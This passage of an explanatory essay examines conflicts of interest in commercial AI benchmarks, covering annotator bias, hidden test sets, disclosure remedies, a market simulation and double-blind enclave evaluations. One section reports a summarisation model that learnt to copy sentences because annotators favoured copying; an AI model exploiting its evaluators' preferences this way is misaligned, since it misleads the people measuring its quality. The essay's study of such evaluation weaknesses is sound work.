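There is good evidence for the first. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by paid workers. In OpenBookQA, where 84 people wrote about 5,500 questions, a model's accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions from people whose work was missing from the training data than on a random sample. Difficulty alone doesn't explain such gaps, because in two of the datasets, adding a few of a prolific writer's examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that person's questions by 10 to 20 points. The effect was marginal in the largest dataset, which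 had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues used a small model that is now very old, and they tested the effect of who wrote the questions, not who judged the answers. They recommended using different people for training and test data, five years before Bansal and Maini's post.

OpenAI ran into the second problem in the same year, with Scale AI's annotators. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write summaries that Scale's annotators would choose, then had Scale's annotators evaluate it. The annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model had mostly learnt to copy whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the annotators were looking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying the first three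 sentences also beat the human summaries, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles, so the annotators already preferred copied text, and training exploited that preference. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. They had no separate group of annotators, so they could not measure how much the overlap mattered.

For a later project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to write and rank training answers, plus a separate group who produced no training data. The results were reassuring, as the two groups ranked the finished models in much the same way. OpenAI also trained scoring models to predict people's choices, which were right 72.4% of the time for annotators whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% of the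 time for other annotators.

This is probably the closest human counterpart to the simulation, and it suggests a much smaller effect, but there are two reasons for caution. First, both groups came from the same suppliers, so they may have shared habits that the public does not have. Second, the models differed so much in quality that a bias of two or three points would not have changed their order. People preferred the best one to GPT-3 85% of the time. The same bias could change the order of the closely matched models at the top of a ranking.

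Using different people for training and evaluation may also not prevent bias if they follow the same procedure. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared rating each answer from 1 to 7 with choosing the better of two. When people used both methods, the results disagreed in 58% of comparisons. The team then built two versions of a model, one guided by ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other by its choices between pairs. When people evaluated them by choosing between pairs, the choice-based version improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-based version by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the choice-based version improved by 4 points and the rating-based version by 5, so the advantage disappeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied all the training feedback, so shared annotators cannot explain this. A curator could therefore favour its customers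 by using the same guidelines for its training data and its tests, even with separate staff.

The simulation's figure of roughly 10% is not an estimate of the effect for Scale or any other curator that uses human judges. A team of experts is more varied than a single model, and the evidence from human studies points to a smaller effect. But none of these studies had the same experts write one developer's training answers and then judge that developer's model against a close rival, which is the case Bansal and Maini worry about.

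The findings on model judges apply more directly when curators use models instead of people to judge answers, as Scale does in its legal ranking. Scale's OpenAI judge follows checklists, but these may not remove the problem, since Awuni and colleagues cite a study that found judges favoured models from their own family in this kind of marking. However, the bias would benefit OpenAI and any developer that had trained on its models' answers, whether or not they had bought data from Scale.

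## What would make a hidden test trustworthy?

Bansal and Maini propose four remedies, with only a sentence or two on each. An evaluator could publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" that declares its conflicts of interest. It could put internal walls between its data business and its testing business, as financial firms do. It could use diverse, independent judges. Companies that help to train models could leave ranking those models to other organisations. The table compares these remedies with the three risks.

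| Remedy | Incentive to favour customers | Test questions that resemble data sold to customers | Annotators who prefer familiar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Incentive Statement | Reveals it but doesn't remove it | Little help, unless it lists the data sold | No help |
| Internal walls | Little help | Helps if the two sides share no material | Helps if the two sides share no annotators |
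| Diverse, independent judges | No help | No help | Helps |
| Separate organisations | Removes it, but a new one may replace it | Helps | Helps if they share no annotators |

### Declaring a conflict

A list of customers would let readers treat a ranking with more caution. The list would be more useful if it also showed what each developer bought, on which subjects and when. Outsiders could then check whether customers do better on the curator's test than on similar tests from other organisations. Developers would probably resist because the list would reveal their current work to rivals. As a compromise, the curator might publish each customer's share of its revenue and, separately, the subjects on which it has sold data.

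One company has already published something close to such a statement. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ranked eleven AI systems on 128 hidden office tasks. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies it ranked. They cite Bansal and Maini and disclose that Iterate paid $245.99 to run the models, took no credits or discounts from the models' vendors, and gave those vendors no chance to reply before publication. They left Iterate's own products out of the ranking, but point out that this does not solve the problem, because Iterate built the test around its own systems.

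They conclude that the conflict "cannot be mitigated by design" and that readers cannot disprove results based on questions they cannot see. They therefore describe the testing procedure in detail, with invented sample tasks, and suggest applying it next to someone else's public questions. The disclosure is unusually frank, but it doesn't show readers whether the ranking is biased.

### Walls, judges and separate organisations

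Financial regulations require firms to separate divisions with conflicting interests. A data curator could similarly have different people write its training data and its tests, and forbid them to share material. But the same owners would profit from both businesses, and guidelines shared by both teams could still favour customers. Financial regulators can check that a bank keeps its divisions separate, whereas readers of a model ranking usually have to trust the company.

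Using diverse judges reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but not of tastes the whole group shares, which is a danger if one company recruited and trained them all. A curator could test for this by having outsiders judge a sample of the same answers under a confidentiality agreement. If the outsiders rated customers' models about as highly as the curator's own annotators did, annotator bias would probably be small. But even a neutral judge would give a high score to a model that had practised for the questions.

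The most thorough remedy is to have separate organisations sell training data and evaluate models. An evaluator that sells no training data has no data customers to favour and has sold no tasks that might resemble its test. It would still need to avoid hiring the same freelance experts as the curators, and it would need funding. If a developer funds it, a different conflict of interest arises, as happened when OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

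Several proposals aim to avoid this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the link between a developer's payment and its evaluation results, though evaluators might still hesitate to upset the industry. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI itself refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind.

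### Hidden questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, repeat Bansal and Maini's objections to Scale's double role, but they want only a test's design to be public. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, which outsiders need in order to judge whether the test makes sense. They want to prevent contamination by keeping the content private, meaning the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining marks into a score.

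Maini and Bansal take their examples to follow from outside language-model testing. The College Board keeps the live questions of the SAT, an American university entrance test, secret, but it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even afterwards. It publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias, and any vendor can submit an algorithm.

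Truong and colleagues rate the openness of SEAL's design as low to moderate, because Scale gives broad task categories but few specifics. They rate trust in Scale as moderate. They rate NIST's openness as moderate and trust in it as high. Because the difference in openness is small, NIST's reputation may owe more to its lack of a commercial stake in the results, which they also mention. If so, a data curator could copy NIST's methods without earning the same trust.

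A public design would expose some kinds of favouritism. If a curator announced its subjects and their weights before testing any models, it could not adjust them later to suit a customer, and readers could question odd choices. A study like the College Board's could go further by checking whether models with equal scores do equally well in real work, whether or not their developers are customers. If customers' models did worse than their scores predicted, the test would probably be favouring them. That comparison requires knowing who the customers are, so a public design works better if the curator also discloses them.

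But it would not show that particular questions resemble tasks the curator has sold, or that its annotators like a customer's style. Truong and colleagues also leave unclear whether the method of combining marks should be public. They count it as content, which they want to keep private, but say elsewhere that scoring criteria should be public. If the method stays private, a curator could follow their advice and still hide the weights that would reveal a biased test.

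They report two more extreme views. Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test may conceal bias and gives an advantage to those with privileged access. They would counter contamination by continually adding and changing questions. HELM, a Stanford project that publishes nearly all its questions, model answers and scoring code, comes close to this. Supporters of full secrecy argue that models can memorise almost anything public, so measuring real ability matters more than letting outsiders reproduce the score.

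Economic theory partly supports secrecy. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), people who don't know which of two sets of weights will decide their reward spread their effort across tasks instead of specialising. But Truong and colleagues also cite work by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), in which groups pool information to work out a hidden rule and some groups learn more than others. A curator's customers could be such a group, since they may be able to infer what the curator tests from the data they buy. These models mainly concern gaming by the people taking a test, so they give little guidance on an evaluator with its own reasons to favour someone.

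### Do private tests give more accurate scores?

Three of the same researchers later examined secrecy with a simulation. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) had six imaginary developers compete for users over 40 monthly rounds, alongside an evaluator, a regulator, investors and the media. Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A test score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise, while user satisfaction weights the same abilities by what users need. The team measured the gap between test scores and user satisfaction on 13 tests. It ran each main condition 10 times with language models making the strategic decisions and 50 times with fixed rules.

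When every test went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 tests and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three widened in all 10 of the language-model runs. The simulation represents privacy mainly by changing a test's weights, on the assumption that hidden questions reward a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. Leaving noise aside, the score minus satisfaction then changes by

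c · (w_private − w_public),

where c is the list of the model's abilities and each w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. For example, suppose a model has 0.6 for reasoning and 0.4 for knowledge. Moving a tenth of the weight from knowledge to reasoning adds 0.02 to its score, but users are no more satisfied than before. This is roughly what happened with clinical reasoning. The public version put 65% of its weight on knowledge, the private version moved some of that to reasoning, and the developers were stronger at reasoning because the 13 tests as a whole rewarded it more.

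The result depends heavily on that assumption about weights. When the private tests kept the public weights, no stable pattern appeared. The outcome also changed with the set of tests. When a test of specialist knowledge was included from the start, clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the fixed-rule runs. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not check whether real hidden tests shift credit in this way. They offer the results as hypotheses, which suggest at most that secrecy doesn't guarantee a more accurate score.

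A smaller experiment comes closer to Bansal and Maini's concern. Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a company that charged developers for extra submissions, counted only the best one, and gave paying developers an early idea of what new tests would reward. The average gap widened slightly in both language-model runs. Two runs can suggest that the gap widens, but they are too few to show by how much, and the evaluator sold access rather than training data. The simulation also leaves out data vendors and disclosure rules, so it cannot show whether a Financial Incentive Statement would help.

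### Hiding the questions from the developer

Hidden questions normally pass through the developer's servers, which is why Scale restricts repeat entries. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test that avoids this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it uses a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it:

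1. One side starts an enclave running software that both sides have agreed on.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of that software, and each side checks it against the fingerprint it expects.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted. Either side may black out parts of its code, provided that those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
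4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the questions and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so this was the first time both sides had real secrets to protect.

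*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more cautious. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the team could not fully inspect or restrict to approved operations, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the proof of what software was running. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the ideal design would require. Still, this setup protects test questions much better than sending them to a developer in readable form and asking it not to keep them.

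The method does not address the evaluator's own interests, so a data curator's sales and shared annotators could still skew a double-blind test. It could also make favouritism harder to detect, since a developer that never sees the questions cannot complain that they are unfair. An enclave might help if a curator used it to compare its hidden questions with the data it had sold and published only a measure of their similarity, but the pilot did not try this.

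AVERI took no payment for its work, according to MINT Research, and gave Google a confidential report. Neither organisation published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot therefore showed that the method can work, but it gave the public no result to use.

### Which standards apply to commercial rankings?

The broadest guidance is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. It recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their relationship with the developer. It is meant for evaluators in general, so it covers commercial rankings such as SEAL as well as safety assessments. It also recommends holding back some test data and describes impartial third parties as well suited to keeping it. But the guidance is voluntary and does not specify how much detail a company should give about its sales.

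The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators running automated tests, mostly of capabilities. The network advises checking automated graders for bias and comparing their marks with human judgments on a representative sample. A curator that uses a model as judge could follow this advice. However, the document does not cover building new tests, which is where a curator has the most opportunity to favour a customer.

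In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Dave and colleagues say these cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest). A company that publishes rankings could adopt them, but a strict recusal rule would probably stop a data curator from ranking its own customers, and would stop Scale from ranking Meta.

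New binding rules mainly concern safety. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with the state's safety law. This requirement applies to developers and does not make companies that publish model rankings disclose their customers.
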